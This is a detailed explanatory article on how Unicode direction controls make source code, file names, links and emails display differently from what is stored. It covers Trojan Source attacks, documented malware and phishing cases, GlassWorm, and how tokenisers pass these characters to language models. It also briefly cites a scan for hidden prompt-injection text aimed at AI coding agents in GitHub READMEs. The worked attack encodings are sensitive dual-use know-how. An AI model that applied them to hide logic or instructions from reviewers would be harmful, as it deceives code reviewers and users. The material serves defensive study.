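Level:                       00000  0  11111222222
Reverse level 2:             then [RLI]''' ;nruter
Reverse levels 1 and above:  then [RLI]return; '''
Displayed:                   then return; '''
```

The word changes places with the punctuation but remains readable.

In Boucher and Anderson's version, the account starts with 100 and the program calls the function to subtract 50. Someone who reads the displayed code expects a balance of 50, but the balance stays at 100 because the function returns before the subtraction. The adaptation by tinvaan happens to show the early return in another way, because its subtraction line uses a variable that the function never defines. Running that line would normally stop the program with an error, but the program never reaches it.

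The attacker also has to find a place in the docstring where the word "return" fits. "Then return" is a natural end to a description of what a function does.

### The missing check in C

Commenting-out does the reverse: text that appears to be code is inside a comment, so it never runs. Boucher and Anderson's example is a C program that sets a variable called isAdmin to false and then appears to print "You are an admin." only if isAdmin is true. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the introductory page on the Trojan Source website, shows it as a reader would see it. The condition follows a short comment, and the instruction to print appears to depend on it:

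```
/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
    (prints the message)
/* end admins only */ }
```

In C, a comment starts with /* and ends with */, and braces enclose the instructions that depend on a condition. Red Hat lists the characters of the line with the condition one by one, which makes it possible to work out the levels. The text outside the isolates contains no strong character, so the paragraph level is 0 by default:

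```
Stored:  /*[RLO] } [LRI]if (isAdmin)[PDI] [LRI] begin admins only */
Level:   00     111  1  222222222222  1  1  1  222222222222222222222
```

RLO opens a right-to-left span at level 1, and each LRI opens a left-to-right block at level 2 inside it, out of the override's reach. PDI closes the first block, but nothing closes the second one or the override, so both last until the end of the line. Rule X9 removes RLO, and rule L2 then reverses the line in two passes:

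```
Reverse level 2:             /* } [LRI])nimdAsi( fi[PDI] [LRI]/* ylno snimda nigeb
Reverse levels 1 and above:  /* begin admins only */[LRI] [PDI]if (isAdmin)[LRI] }
Mirror at odd levels:        /* begin admins only */[LRI] [PDI]if (isAdmin)[LRI] {
Displayed:                   /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

The two blocks have swapped places. The second contains the mark that ends the comment, so the comment appears to end before the condition. Because the brace is at level 1, the attacker has to store a closing brace to display an opening one.

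The displayed opening brace needs a partner, or a reader would see a program with unbalanced braces. The effect of the controls ends with the line, so the attacker has to prepare another one further down:

```
Stored:     /* end admins only [RLO] { [LRI]*/
Displayed:  /* end admins only */ }
```

In the stored text, both braces and the entire condition are inside comments. The compiler processes one variable declaration and an unconditional print statement, so the program prints "You are an admin."

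This is more worrying than a function that stops too soon, because a reviewer can see a security check on the screen that the program does not contain. If the only instruction that uses a variable ends up inside a comment, though, a compiler may warn that the variable is unused. Boucher and Anderson got this warning from the Rust compiler and describe it as trivial to avoid.

Other writers have since added variants. JDriven's *Trojans in your source code* (2021) describes one called commenting-in, in which code that runs appears to be part of a comment. In its Python example, "amount -= 70" appears to be in a comment, but it runs, and the script prints an amount of 30. JDriven treats the early return as a form of commenting-in.

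### The stretched string

A stretched string is longer than it appears. The text that seems to follow it on the line, such as a comment, is part of the string. The C version contains this line, as the warning that Red Hat reproduces from GCC shows:

```
Stored:     if (strcmp(access_level, "user[RLO] [LRI]// Check if admin[PDI] [LRI]")) {
Displayed:  if (strcmp(access_level, "user")) { // Check if admin
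```

The function strcmp compares two strings, and the instructions after the condition run only if they differ. The program has set access_level to "user", so the displayed code should print nothing. But the string stored in the file also contains spaces, direction controls and the words of the apparent comment, so it differs from "user" and the program prints "You are an admin."

The reordering works as in the commenting-out example. The closing quotation mark, the two brackets and the brace form a block at level 2, which swaps places with the block that contains the apparent comment. The brace keeps its normal shape this time because its level is even.

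This technique needs direction controls the least. Boucher and Anderson acknowledge that an attacker may find it simpler to make a string comparison fail without reordering any text, by inserting an invisible zero-width space or replacing a letter with a homoglyph, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. Their companion attack on function names also relies on homoglyphs.

The technique also works outside strings. An attacker can stretch JavaScript's notation for text patterns in the same way, and Ruby allows direction controls in variable names.

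### Threat model, and copy and paste

The attacker in Boucher and Anderson's threat model wants to put hidden logic into a particular piece of software. To do this, they must be able to change the source code of the software or of a package it uses, for example through a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainers review). Alternatively, they can post sample code where the software's developers will copy it, for example on a programming Q&A website.

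Open-source projects accept changes from strangers and rely mainly on human review to catch malicious code. The Trojan Source attack is designed to defeat that review, so it is most useful to an attacker whose changes will be reviewed. Someone who can already alter a company's code without review has much less need for it. If a malicious change is accepted into a widely used package, it can reach every program that includes the package.

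An attacker who relies on developers copying code needs no access to the target's code. Boucher and Anderson report that direction controls survive copy and paste in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems. Red Hat's security bulletin *RHSB-2021-007 Trojan source attacks (CVE-2021-42574,CVE-2021-42694)* (2021) reports the same of most modern systems. A developer who copies a function from a web page may therefore bring any controls it contains into a protected project, and colleagues will receive the change from someone they trust.

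Boucher and Anderson cite research on developers who copy insecure code from sites such as Stack Overflow as evidence that the attack could spread this way. The research shows that such copying is common, but it covers code whose flaws are visible, and it does not show that anyone has copied a Trojan Source attack into a product. An attacker who relies on copying also has little control over whose software the code ends up in.

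Boucher and Anderson called the attack "potentially devastating" in their announcement, but Red Hat rated its severity as moderate. Red Hat described it as a problem with how development tools implement Unicode, not a flaw in its own products.

### Tests in twelve languages

The 2021 announcement listed eight programming languages in which the attack worked: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The conference paper added SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. For each language, Boucher and Anderson wrote simple programs and ran them with a compiler or interpreter in common use. All twelve languages were vulnerable to all three techniques, though some of the displayed code looked unusual:

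| Languages | Early return | Commenting-out | Stretched string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL | Normal style | Normal style | Normal style |
| C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Bash | Unusual style | Normal style | Normal style |
| Assembly, Solidity | Normal style | Normal style | Unusual style |

The early return suits Python because three quotation marks look the same in either direction. In C, the mark that ends a comment is */, and a right-to-left span displays it as /*, which looks like the start of another comment. The attacker cannot easily keep it in order with an isolate, because the PDI that closes the isolate would come after the end of the comment, where compilers usually reject it. Boucher and Anderson instead ended the comment with /*/, which reads the same backwards:

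```
Stored:     /* Say hello; newline[RLI] /*/ return 0 ;
Displayed:  /* Say hello; newline; return 0 /*/
```

A C compiler ends the comment at the last two characters of `/*/` and treats `return 0` as code, so the program prints nothing, although it appears to print a greeting. An attentive reviewer might question the extra slash or a semicolon in the middle of a comment.

Commenting-out avoids this problem in C because no code has to run after the comment on the same line. The attacker can put the end of the comment in an isolate and leave the isolate open until the line ends.

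Boucher and Anderson's code repository lists the version of each tool they tested, including Python 3.9.5 and 3.7.10, Node.js 16.4.1 for JavaScript, and version 1.53.0 of the Rust compiler. They tested the Bash examples in zsh, a different command interpreter that can run many of the same scripts. JDriven separately reports a working stretched string in a Bash script.

According to Boucher and Anderson, the C# compiler accepts direction controls anywhere in a variable name and ignores them, so the name refers to the same variable with or without them. An attacker writing C# can therefore put the controls in variable names as well as in comments and strings.

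The attack also works with encodings other than UTF-8. Boucher and Anderson repeated their experiments with the Chinese standard GB18030 and the Israeli standard SI1311:2002 and got the same results. They argue that any standard for international text has to let writers change the display order, so a successor to Unicode would probably allow the same attack.

### Solidity's incomplete check

Solidity was the only one of the twelve languages whose compiler had any protection before the disclosure. Programmers use it to write smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The compiler stopped with an error if it found an override or an embedding, but it accepted isolates. Boucher and Anderson demonstrated this gap with version 0.8.16.

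Isolates are enough for the attack. The Python early return uses a single RLI and no override at all. The C commenting-out example does contain an RLO, but an attacker can replace it with an RLI:

```
Stored:     /*[RLI] } [LRI]if (isAdmin)[PDI] [LRI] begin admins only */
Displayed:  /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

The line looks exactly the same with RLI as with RLO. RLO forces the brace and the spaces to be treated as right-to-left. With RLI, they are neutral characters at level 1, and no left-to-right letter outside the inner blocks is next to them, so they take the right-to-left direction of that level. Everything else that has to move is already in its own LRI block. Solidity uses the same comment marks as C, so a check for overrides and embeddings would accept this line.

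Boucher and Anderson do not say why the compiler's developers left out isolates, which are newer than overrides and embeddings.

Foundry's *Right-to-left override character*, a documentation page for a tool that checks Solidity code for mistakes, gives a reason to take the attack seriously: smart contracts are public, and auditors often read them on screen. The tool flags RLO and other direction controls in names, strings and comments.

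### Editors and code-hosting sites in October 2021

To find out which software would display the deceptive version, Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in ten code editors and on three websites where developers store and review code. They used computers with Windows 10, macOS Big Sur and Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux. In the table, "deceptive" means that the program displayed the code as the attacker would want:

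| Program | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code, Atom | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Emacs | Deceptive | Showed underscores | Deceptive |
| Eclipse | Garbled | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Visual Studio | Garbled | Deceptive | Not available |
| Xcode | Not available | Deceptive | Not available |
| Vim | Garbled | Showed code points | Showed code points |
| Sublime Text | Did not reorder | Did not reorder | Did not reorder |
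| IntelliJ | Showed the controls | Showed the controls | Showed the controls |
| Notepad++ | Showed the controls | Not available | Not available |
| GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | Deceptive in Chrome, Firefox and Edge | Deceptive in Chrome, Firefox and Edge; wrong order in Safari | Deceptive in Chrome and Firefox |

These results describe the software before its makers responded to the disclosure, and several of the programs have since changed. At the time, six of the ten editors displayed the deceptive version on at least one operating system.

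Several editors, including Emacs, Eclipse and Vim, behaved differently on different computers. On the three websites, the results depended on the browser, not the site, which suggests that the sites sent the stored text and the browser arranged it. Two people reviewing the same change could therefore have seen different code if one used Chrome and the other used Safari or Sublime Text.

### What reviewers might notice

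Boucher and Anderson write on their website, in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, that these encodings "produce no visual artifacts". They are more careful in their paper, where they discuss several clues that the encodings are present.

One of them is colour. Most code editors show comments, strings and instructions in different colours. An editor that chooses colours based on the stored text would show the false condition in the C example in the colour of a comment, and the word "return" in the Python docstring in the colour of an instruction. In practice, Boucher and Anderson found that whether strange colours appeared depended on both the editor and the attack.

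Cursor movement can also reveal the attack. In many programs the cursor follows the stored order, so it jumps to another part of the line when someone uses the arrow keys or selects text one character at a time. Red Hat mentions colour and reversed cursor movement as hints in some editors. A reviewer who only reads a proposed change on a web page has no reason to move a cursor through it.

Boucher and Anderson expect that most developers would not notice unusual colours, let alone investigate them, and suspect that few pay enough attention to catch a jumping cursor when reviewing a lot of code. They also point out that an attacker can try several versions in the target organisation's editors and choose the one that looks most normal. These expectations are reasonable, but Boucher and Anderson did not test them on reviewers. Their examples, which others can check, establish that the programs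 behave differently from the code on the screen, but cannot show how often reviewers would miss an attack or how often anyone has tried one.

Reviewers sometimes catch small, deliberate changes. Boucher and Anderson mention that experienced developers spotted a 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in an operating-system kernel by writing = in place of ==. Anyone who read that line closely could see the change. Close reading of the displayed code does not help against a Trojan Source attack, so the reviewer has to notice a side effect or inspect the stored characters. Testing may also expose the attack. The demonstration programs would fail at once because they print a message that should not appear, so a real attacker would need a change that ordinary tests do not reveal.

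In Red Hat's article, a developer describes working on a GCC warning about the attack and trying it on Boucher and Anderson's examples. The reordering made the first results hard to understand, so the developer wrote a script that prints every character of a line with its code point and name, and then changed GCC's warnings to display the controls as visible codes. This is one person's experience, and it concerns understanding an attack that the compiler had already found, but it suggests that even an expert looking at the right line may need to see the stored characters to work out what the code does.

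## Misuse found in the field: file names, links, messages and public code

Most documented misuse of direction controls involves file names. These are an easier target than source code because the displayed text only has to look like a file name, whereas a Trojan Source attack has to display as valid code. On Windows, the letters after the last full stop determine which program opens a file, and many people have learned to check them before opening an attachment. With a single RLO, an attacker can make a program's name appear to end in "doc" or "pdf", as in the earlier "annexe.pdf" example.

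### Disguised file names

A writer for The Georgia Straight, a Vancouver newspaper, found no reported use of RLO to spread malware before 2010. That year, "I Love You"-style spam emails carried a malicious program called SASFIS, whose file name contained an RLO that made it look like a text file. Unicode specialists and security researchers had known about the danger since at least 2006.

In September 2011, two security companies warned of the trick. One of them, Commtouch, told KrebsOnSecurity (2011), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, that spammers had been sending such files since mid-August. The emails claimed to be about UPS parcels, credit card errors, invoices or electronic payments. The spammers put the files in zip archives, which many mail programs could not reliably scan. One of the files, which installed malware called Bredolab, looked like a Word document:

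```
Stored:     CORP_INVOICE_08.14.2011_Pr.phyl[RLO]cod.exe
Displayed:  CORP_INVOICE_08.14.2011_Pr.phylexe.doc
```

Krebs gives the stored ending as "doc.exe", with the RLO just before the d. Under the Unicode rules, that name would display with the ending "exe.cod". To display as "exe.doc", the stored letters must have been "cod.exe". His test supports this. He renamed a copy of the Windows command prompt so that it appeared as "evilexe.doc", first on Windows 7 and then on a Mac, and tried to send it through Gmail. Gmail refused to send an executable file, and its warning contained the letters "cod.exe".

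Part of the warning also appeared backwards, probably because Gmail had inserted the file name, with its unclosed override, into the warning's text. Isolates, which can prevent this, did not exist yet.

Commtouch's co-founder said that malware outbreaks had come every 10 to 14 days in 2010 but now sometimes came three times a day. His figures cover malware spam in general, so they do not show how many messages contained an RLO.

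The other company was Avast, which called the malware it found "Unitrix". According to SPAMfighter's *Hackers Turn over File Characters for Camouflaging Their Malware*, one file's stored name ended in "gpj.exe", but the file looked like a photograph to its recipient.

Attackers later used the trick in a messaging app. Kaspersky described these attacks in 2018 on its research site, in Securelist's *Zero-day vulnerability in Telegram*. The victims used Telegram's program for Windows. They received what appeared to be an image but was a JavaScript file, which Windows can run:

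```
Stored:     photo_high_re[RLO]gnp.js
Displayed:  photo_high_resj.png
```

In the displayed name, the s of "js" completes the word "res", so the only oddity is a stray j. Unless someone had turned off the usual Windows security warning, it appeared when the recipient clicked on the file, and the file ran only if the recipient then chose to run it.

Kaspersky learned of the flaw in Telegram in October 2017 and found that attackers had been using it since March of that year. Some installed a program that took commands in Russian through a Telegram bot. Others opened a decoy image and mined cryptocurrency in the background. On one attacker's server, Kaspersky found copies of victims' Telegram folders, which included an encrypted store of their documents, recordings and photographs. Kaspersky told Telegram's developers and later reported that the flaw no longer occurred.

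All the cases Kaspersky detected were in Russia, and it concluded that apparently only Russian criminals had known about the flaw. But the cases came from data that Kaspersky's own products send back, so their location may partly reflect where its customers live. Kaspersky says the full scope of the attacks is unknown.

Later cases show that the disguised file need not be a program. In early 2022, the email security company Vade Secure found a phishing campaign against Microsoft 365 users in which a web page posed as a recorded voice message, according to Malwarebytes' *URI spoofing flaw could phish WhatsApp, Signal, Instagram, and iMessage users*. In August 2023, KrebsOnSecurity (2023) described an email that asked a reader to complete an American tax form. Its attachment looked like a PDF document:

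```
Stored:     [RLO]fdp.eml
Displayed:  lme.pdf
```

An .eml file is a saved email. When opened, this one displayed a fake Microsoft alert with a link that went through LinkedIn to a fake login page. A rule that blocks only executable files would not stop it.

The reader became suspicious when he tried to rename the file and the right arrow key moved the cursor to the left. Boucher and Anderson doubted that many code reviewers would notice a jumping cursor. This reader's case is weak evidence against that, because he was editing a short file name that already seemed odd to him, and people who noticed nothing had no reason to write to a journalist.

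He also said that Microsoft's email service had let the message through with all its detection features turned on. When he sent the same email through Mimecast, a competing security service, it renamed the attachment "___fdp.eml". He and Krebs's article credit Mimecast with detecting the trick. A commenter on the article argued that Mimecast had not recognized the character and had replaced it with underscores, so the protection was luck.

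Criminals are not the only users. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, covers the use of RLO to disguise names and has the number T1036.002. The version of May 2026 lists five groups, under the names that security researchers have given them:

| Group | Reported use |
|---|---|
| BlackTech | Disguised the names of malicious email attachments |
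| BRONZE BUTLER | Deceived victims into running several kinds of malware |
| Ferocious Kitten | Made programs appear to have other file extensions |
| Ke3chang | Disguised .scr and .exe files attached to targeted phishing emails |
| Scarlet Mimic | Disguised self-extracting archives attached to targeted phishing emails |

For Scarlet Mimic, the entry lists the left-to-right override (LRO). This is probably a mistake, because LRO leaves Latin letters in their usual order and could not disguise an extension by itself. The catalogue also lists no malware under this technique, although several security companies have reported that the Sirefef family used it.

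Together, these reports show that attackers used the trick repeatedly between 2010 and 2023. They do not give a rate, because none of them compares the number of disguised files with the total number of malicious attachments received in that period.

### A false service name in Windows

When an attacker disguises a file extension, the real extension usually stays visible in reverse. The "exe" in "phylexe.doc" looks unchanged because it reads the same in both directions, and "eml" appears as "lme". An attacker who controls the whole name can avoid leaving these traces.

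The malware family Sirefef, also known as ZeroAccess, did this to stay hidden on computers that it had already infected. Malwarebytes' *Sophos Discovers ZeroAccess Using RLO* (2013) dates the discovery to the end of July 2013. Windows keeps its settings in a database called the registry, which includes a list of services, or programs that run in the background. One legitimate service, which keeps Google's software up to date, has the name "gupdate". Sirefef added another, whose name Trend Micro recorded:

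```
Stored:     [RLO]etadpug
Displayed:  gupdate
```

Roberts's *Reversal of fortune*, a post from Microsoft's malware research team, shows two "gupdate" entries side by side in the registry. They also look almost identical in the list of services, including their descriptions. Both can exist because their stored names differ. Roberts warns that someone making a quick check might not realise the computer was infected.

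This disguise also depends on the program that displays the name. Roberts notes that it fails in a view without Unicode support. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the graphical registry editor in Windows, regedit, displays the reversed characters, but the command-line tool reg.exe does not by default, so the same entry appears under different names in the two tools.

Sirefef also put an RLO and various unprintable characters in folder names. Trend Micro found them in the path to a file called "GoogleUpdate.exe". Malwarebytes quotes the Sophos researcher James Wyke as saying that the aim was to make the malware harder to identify and remove. These names had to withstand repeated inspection, unlike the file names Krebs described, which only had to deceive a person for one click.

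### Reversed text in messages

Spammers have used RLO in the opposite way, to display ordinary text to a person while a program receives nonsense. LevelBlue, a security company, describes a phishing email that stored its text backwards:

```
Stored:     [RLO]remotsuc raeD
Displayed:  Dear customer
```

The same email stored "click on the link below" as "woleb knil eht no kcilc". A filter that searches the stored text for stock phrases would not find this one, and the recipient would see nothing unusual. The sender wrote the control character as an HTML code, which the mail program converts into the character itself before displaying the message.

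Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014) dates the case to September 2014 and credits Brian Bebeau of the security company Trustwave with discovering it. The article mistakenly calls the control a left-to-right override, while LevelBlue correctly identifies it as a right-to-left override. MITRE's entry on Scarlet Mimic probably also has the direction wrong.

Neither account shows that the trick worked. LevelBlue says only that filters would probably miss the reversed phrases, and Virus Bulletin notes that filters by then examined far more than an email's words. The method was used in real emails before researchers tried similar reordering perturbations on language models. In both cases, the stored text changes while the displayed text stays normal.

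A 2011 post on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, warned that an RLO in an email address could mislead people about where a reply is going, even if they check the "To" field before sending it. The post did not report an attack.

### Reordered links

Messaging apps turn web addresses into links that people can tap, and several apps used to obey an RLO inside an address. Malwarebytes reported flaws in four apps in 2022, and MITRE's *CVE-2022-28345*, an entry in a public register of security flaws, describes one in Signal. The table gives the affected versions:

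| App | On iOS | On Android |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Messenger | 227.0 and earlier | 228.1.0.10.116 and earlier |
| Instagram | 106.0 and earlier | 107.0.0.11 and earlier |
| iMessage | 14.3 and earlier | Not available |
| WhatsApp | 2.19.80 and earlier | 2.19.222 and earlier |
| Signal | Before 5.34 | Not listed |

The Signal entry explains what an attacker needs. A web address can begin with a subdomain, a label that the owner of the domain is free to choose. If the attacker chooses "gepj", "fdp" or "xcod", an RLO displays it as "jpeg", "pdf" or "docx". The override also moves it from the start of the address to the end, where people expect to find a file extension:

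```
Stored:     [RLO]gepj.site.example
Displayed:  elpmaxe.etis.jpeg
```

This shows only the reversed part of the link. According to the entry, the whole link could appear to lead to any website. In Signal, the flaw affected addresses that began with a non-breaking space and contained a hash sign.

Malwarebytes reports that the trick failed when the news site BleepingComputer tried it in Gmail, Outlook.com and Protonmail. An entry in the register shows only that the software had the flaw, not that anyone has used it to attack users. Such entries are therefore closer to Boucher and Anderson's demonstrations than to the file-name cases, where analysts recovered malware.

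Varonis' *BIDI Swap* (2025) is another demonstration, and the method it describes does not need a direction control. Varonis, a data security company, combined Latin and right-to-left letters in the same web address, so that the bidirectional algorithm moved parts of the address without any instruction from an invisible character. The rules produce this result for an address in which capitals stand for Hebrew letters:

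```
Stored:     https://bank.example.ABC.DEF/GHI
Displayed:  https://bank.example.IHG/FED.CBA
```

This address leads to a site whose domain is ABC.DEF. The owner of that domain can put any subdomain in front of it, including "bank.example". The algorithm treats everything from the first Hebrew letter onwards as right-to-left text, so it moves the real domain to the right of the slash, where it looks like the name of a page. The familiar Latin name stays at the left, where a reader of English would look for the domain.

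Varonis tested its addresses in several browsers. Chrome's developers have known of the problem for more than ten years. Chrome warns about some look-alike addresses, but Varonis found that the warning covered only certain well-known domains. Firefox highlights the important part of the domain. Microsoft told Varonis it had resolved the issue in Edge, but the display seemed unchanged. Varonis considered Arc's display correct, but Arc's developer has stopped work on the browser.

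The address contains no invisible characters, so a filter for direction controls would accept it. The line of program code with a Hebrew variable name has the same problem, but in an address someone could choose the letters to mislead readers.

### Searches of public code

Case reports cover only problems that someone noticed. A scan counts every match for a chosen pattern, so it can be used to calculate a rate, but only for that pattern.

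To find out whether anyone had used the Trojan Source attack before they published it, Boucher and Anderson wrote a search pattern for direction controls still open at the end of a comment or string. Each of their demonstrations contains at least one such control. GitHub ran the pattern on all public commits (saved sets of changes) it received from January to mid-October 2021 that contained source code in anything other than a markup language.

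Of more than 1 billion commits, 7,444 matched, or fewer than one in 130,000. They led to 2,096 different files that were still public in October. Boucher and Anderson classed 98.8 per cent of the results as false positives, and they give three examples of clearly harmless ones:

- file paths that began with an LRE
- badly formed strings in languages that really do run from right to left
- direction controls in text templates that programmers had adapted for different languages

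They suspect that most of the false positives came from programming tools that insert a direction control to fix the direction of some text but do not close it. If so, many of the programmers probably did not know the characters were there.

The figure of 98.8 per cent means that an unterminated control in public code was nearly always innocent. A program checking for such controls would still not constantly interrupt its users, because so few commits contained one. Boucher and Anderson likewise caution against predicting a high false-positive rate for compilers and editors from their results.

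The other 1.2 per cent would be about 25 files, if the percentage refers to files and not commits. None of Boucher and Anderson's examples is an attack on somebody else's software, so the examples support a more modest conclusion than their claim that people were exploiting similar techniques.

One example came from Slither, a tool that checks smart contracts for mistakes. Slither already searched for RLO characters, and its developers had included a sample contract to explain why. In the sample, an RLO swaps the displayed order of two variables that the contract passes to a function, so "a,b" would appear as "b,a". The trick suits one-letter variable names because an override would display longer names backwards. Passing two values in the wrong order could matter a great deal in a program that handles money.

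In other files, programmers had used direction controls to make JavaScript harder to read, which Boucher and Anderson note is not necessarily malicious. The search also found several programs that generate disguised file extensions. These are the closest match to real attacks, though the attacks they match are the ones on file names described above. Two of the organisations that Boucher and Anderson had warned in confidence had been trying out the technique in public before the agreed disclosure date.

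After publication, Boucher and Anderson also found a GitHub discussion in which someone had told the developers of the Go language about a technique similar to the stretched string. The discussion did not lead to a change in the software. So at least one other person had thought of something close to the attack, even though the scan found no victims.

The scan is good evidence that Trojan Source attacks were absent or very rare in the public code that GitHub received in those nine and a half months. However, GitHub did not search private code, and the researchers could examine only files that were still public. The pattern also misses reordering done with a mark, with properly closed controls or with Hebrew letters alone. Most importantly, the scan ended before the attack became public. Publication gave attackers working examples and defenders a reason to look for attacks, so the 2021 rate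 is a poor guide to later years.

Contributors to the Rust project made a similar check of crates.io, the public registry of Rust packages. They scanned everything ever submitted to it and found no evidence of exploitation. Their search went further back than GitHub's but covered only one language.

### GlassWorm and other invisible characters

In October 2025, the company Koi Security discovered malware called GlassWorm in extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code. GlassWorm hid code using variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally choose between different appearances of the character before them. Variation selectors do not change the order of the text, so GlassWorm is not a Trojan Source attack, though its use of invisible characters makes it easy to mistake for one.

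iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reported seven infected extensions on 17 October, with more than 10,700 downloads from Open VSX, a public registry of extensions. Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* later gave a total of more than 35,000 downloads. The malware stole developers' passwords and access tokens and, as SecurityWeek reported, used them to infect further packages.

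According to Endor Labs, the malware hid its code in a string of 6,492 Unicode variation selectors, which looked like blank space in an editor. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, and a byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. To convert most selectors to bytes, the malware subtracted the hexadecimal number E0100 from the code point and added 16. U+E0154, for example, became 100, the number for a lower-case d. The string produced encoded text, which the malware decoded into a JavaScript program and ran.

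A Trojan Source attack rearranges visible text and needs only an ordinary compiler to work, whereas GlassWorm's hidden text did nothing without a decoder, which the extension also had to include. On macOS the decoder was a readable JavaScript file, but on Windows and Linux it was a compiled program that a reviewer could not simply read. A search for the twelve direction controls would have found nothing in the hidden string. Endor Labs says that the Trojan Source research led GitHub and many editors to warn about suspicious characters, but that common tools still largely failed to reveal variation selectors.

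No well-documented package attack from 2024 to 2026 seems to have relied on direction controls. This may be because an attacker who has already taken over a package has more use for variation selectors, which can hide an entire program, than for direction controls, which can only rearrange text that remains visible.

A more recent scan of GitHub does not settle the matter. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for hidden text addressed to AI systems that read and write code. In about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, they looked only for HTML comments, which GitHub does not display. In README files, the introductory pages of software projects, they also looked for invisible Unicode characters. These READMEs came from the two million projects with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and from 250,000 new projects.

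Nakibly and Babo found hidden text addressed to AI systems in the READMEs of 107 projects and classed four cases as attacks. The text could be hidden with HTML comments, white lettering, style rules or invisible Unicode, a category that combines bidirectional overrides with tag characters, zero-width characters and variation selectors. The total therefore doesn't show how many projects used direction controls. Nakibly and Babo did not search source files, where a Trojan Source attack would be.

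## What a language model receives when text contains direction controls

Before text reaches a language model, an application normally reads it from a file or message, a cleaning step may change some characters, and a tokeniser splits the result into units called tokens. Any of these programs can delete a direction control or pass it on. They don't normally run the bidirectional algorithm, because they don't display the text, so the letters stay in stored order.

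### From bytes to tokens

In a UTF-8 file, the override and isolate controls have these bytes:

| Control | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| LRO | U+202D | E2 80 AD |
| RLO | U+202E | E2 80 AE |
| LRI | U+2066 | E2 81 A6 |
| RLI | U+2067 | E2 81 A7 |
| FSI | U+2068 | E2 81 A8 |
| PDI | U+2069 | E2 81 A9 |

UTF-8 divides the sixteen binary digits of such a code point into groups of four, six and six, and puts a fixed prefix before each group. For RLO, this gives:

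```
Code point U+202E:       0010     000000     101110
With UTF-8 prefixes:  1110 0010  10 000000  10 101110
Hexadecimal:             E2         80         AE
```

A byte-level tokeniser, such as the one OpenAI used for GPT-2, starts from these bytes. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation for a popular tokeniser library, explains that the GPT-2 scheme gives each of the 256 byte values its own visible character. The tokeniser can therefore process any input without a special token for unknown characters. RLO appears as "âĢ®" in this notation.

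The tokeniser then joins bytes that often occurred together in the text used to build it. RLO's first two bytes, E2 80, also begin curly quotation marks and dashes, so many tokenisers probably join them into one token and use two tokens for RLO instead of three. Either way, the tokens represent the same three bytes, and the model receives the control.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested ten tokenisers on 130 invisible characters, including nine direction controls. They wanted to hide marks in documents so that an author could later find out whether someone had trained a model on them. They left out RLO because it alters the layout of text. For each of the other characters, they inserted it after a letter A and counted the extra tokens. Five of the results were:

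| Tokeniser | No extra token | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 | 13 | 42 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 105 |
| T5-small | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts cover all 130 characters, including some that take four bytes, such as tag characters. Each direction control takes at most three bytes, so it should need at most three tokens in a byte-level tokeniser. The newest of these tokenisers belongs to a model from January 2025, and later models may differ.

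The result for T5-small, an older Google model, looks different because 124 characters took one token each. The tokeniser probably used its single token for unknown characters every time. Li and colleagues checked only that each character produced a token, which an unknown character also does. If this explanation is right, T5 receives a token showing that something followed the A, but the token is the same for an override and an isolate.

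### Cleaning and normalisation

Some tokenisers change the text before they split it. The tokeniser for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, deletes every direction control by default. Its text-cleaning code, in *bert.rs*, a source file on docs.rs, removes every character that Unicode classes as control, format, unassigned or private use, except tabs and line breaks, which it replaces with spaces. All twelve direction controls are format characters. RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, instead uses a byte-level tokeniser, which did not ignore any of the 130 characters in Li and colleagues' test.

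SentencePiece, Google's tokeniser software, lets the developer of a model choose how to normalise text. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the default rule, nmt_nfkc, combines the Unicode form NFKC with some extra changes to spaces. Another option, "identity", leaves the text unchanged. SentencePiece saves the chosen rule in the model file, so the same rule applies whenever someone uses the model.

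Hugging Face's library has a step called Nmt, which its documentation describes as equivalent to SentencePiece's original preprocessing. The code (*tokenizers 0.23.1*, on docs.rs) replaces the code points from U+200B to U+200F, which include LRM and RLM, with spaces. It has no rule for the other ten direction controls, so overrides and isolates pass through unchanged. This is easy to miss because the documentation says that Nmt removes control characters. Nmt does remove old ASCII control codes, but Unicode classes RLO as a format character.

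Nmt turns six invisible format characters into spaces, which may explain why T5-small, whose tokeniser is a SentencePiece one, ignored exactly six.

Normalising text to the standard Unicode forms NFC or NFKC does not remove any of the direction controls, including overrides and isolates. These forms give equivalent characters the same code points. NFC turns an e followed by a combining accent into a single é, and NFKC also turns the ligature "ﬁ" into the letters f and i. Direction controls have no such equivalents, and they aren't combining marks, so the rules for reordering those marks don't move them.

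The steps have these effects on two short examples:

| Step | [RLO]cba[PDF], displayed as "abc" | x = [RLM]10 - 5, displayed as "x = 5 - 10" |
|---|---|---|
| NFC or NFKC | [RLO]cba[PDF] | x = [RLM]10 - 5 |
| BERT's text cleaning | cba | x = 10 - 5 |
| Hugging Face's Nmt step | [RLO]cba[PDF] | x = [space]10 - 5 |

None of them produces the displayed order.

### Applications and websites

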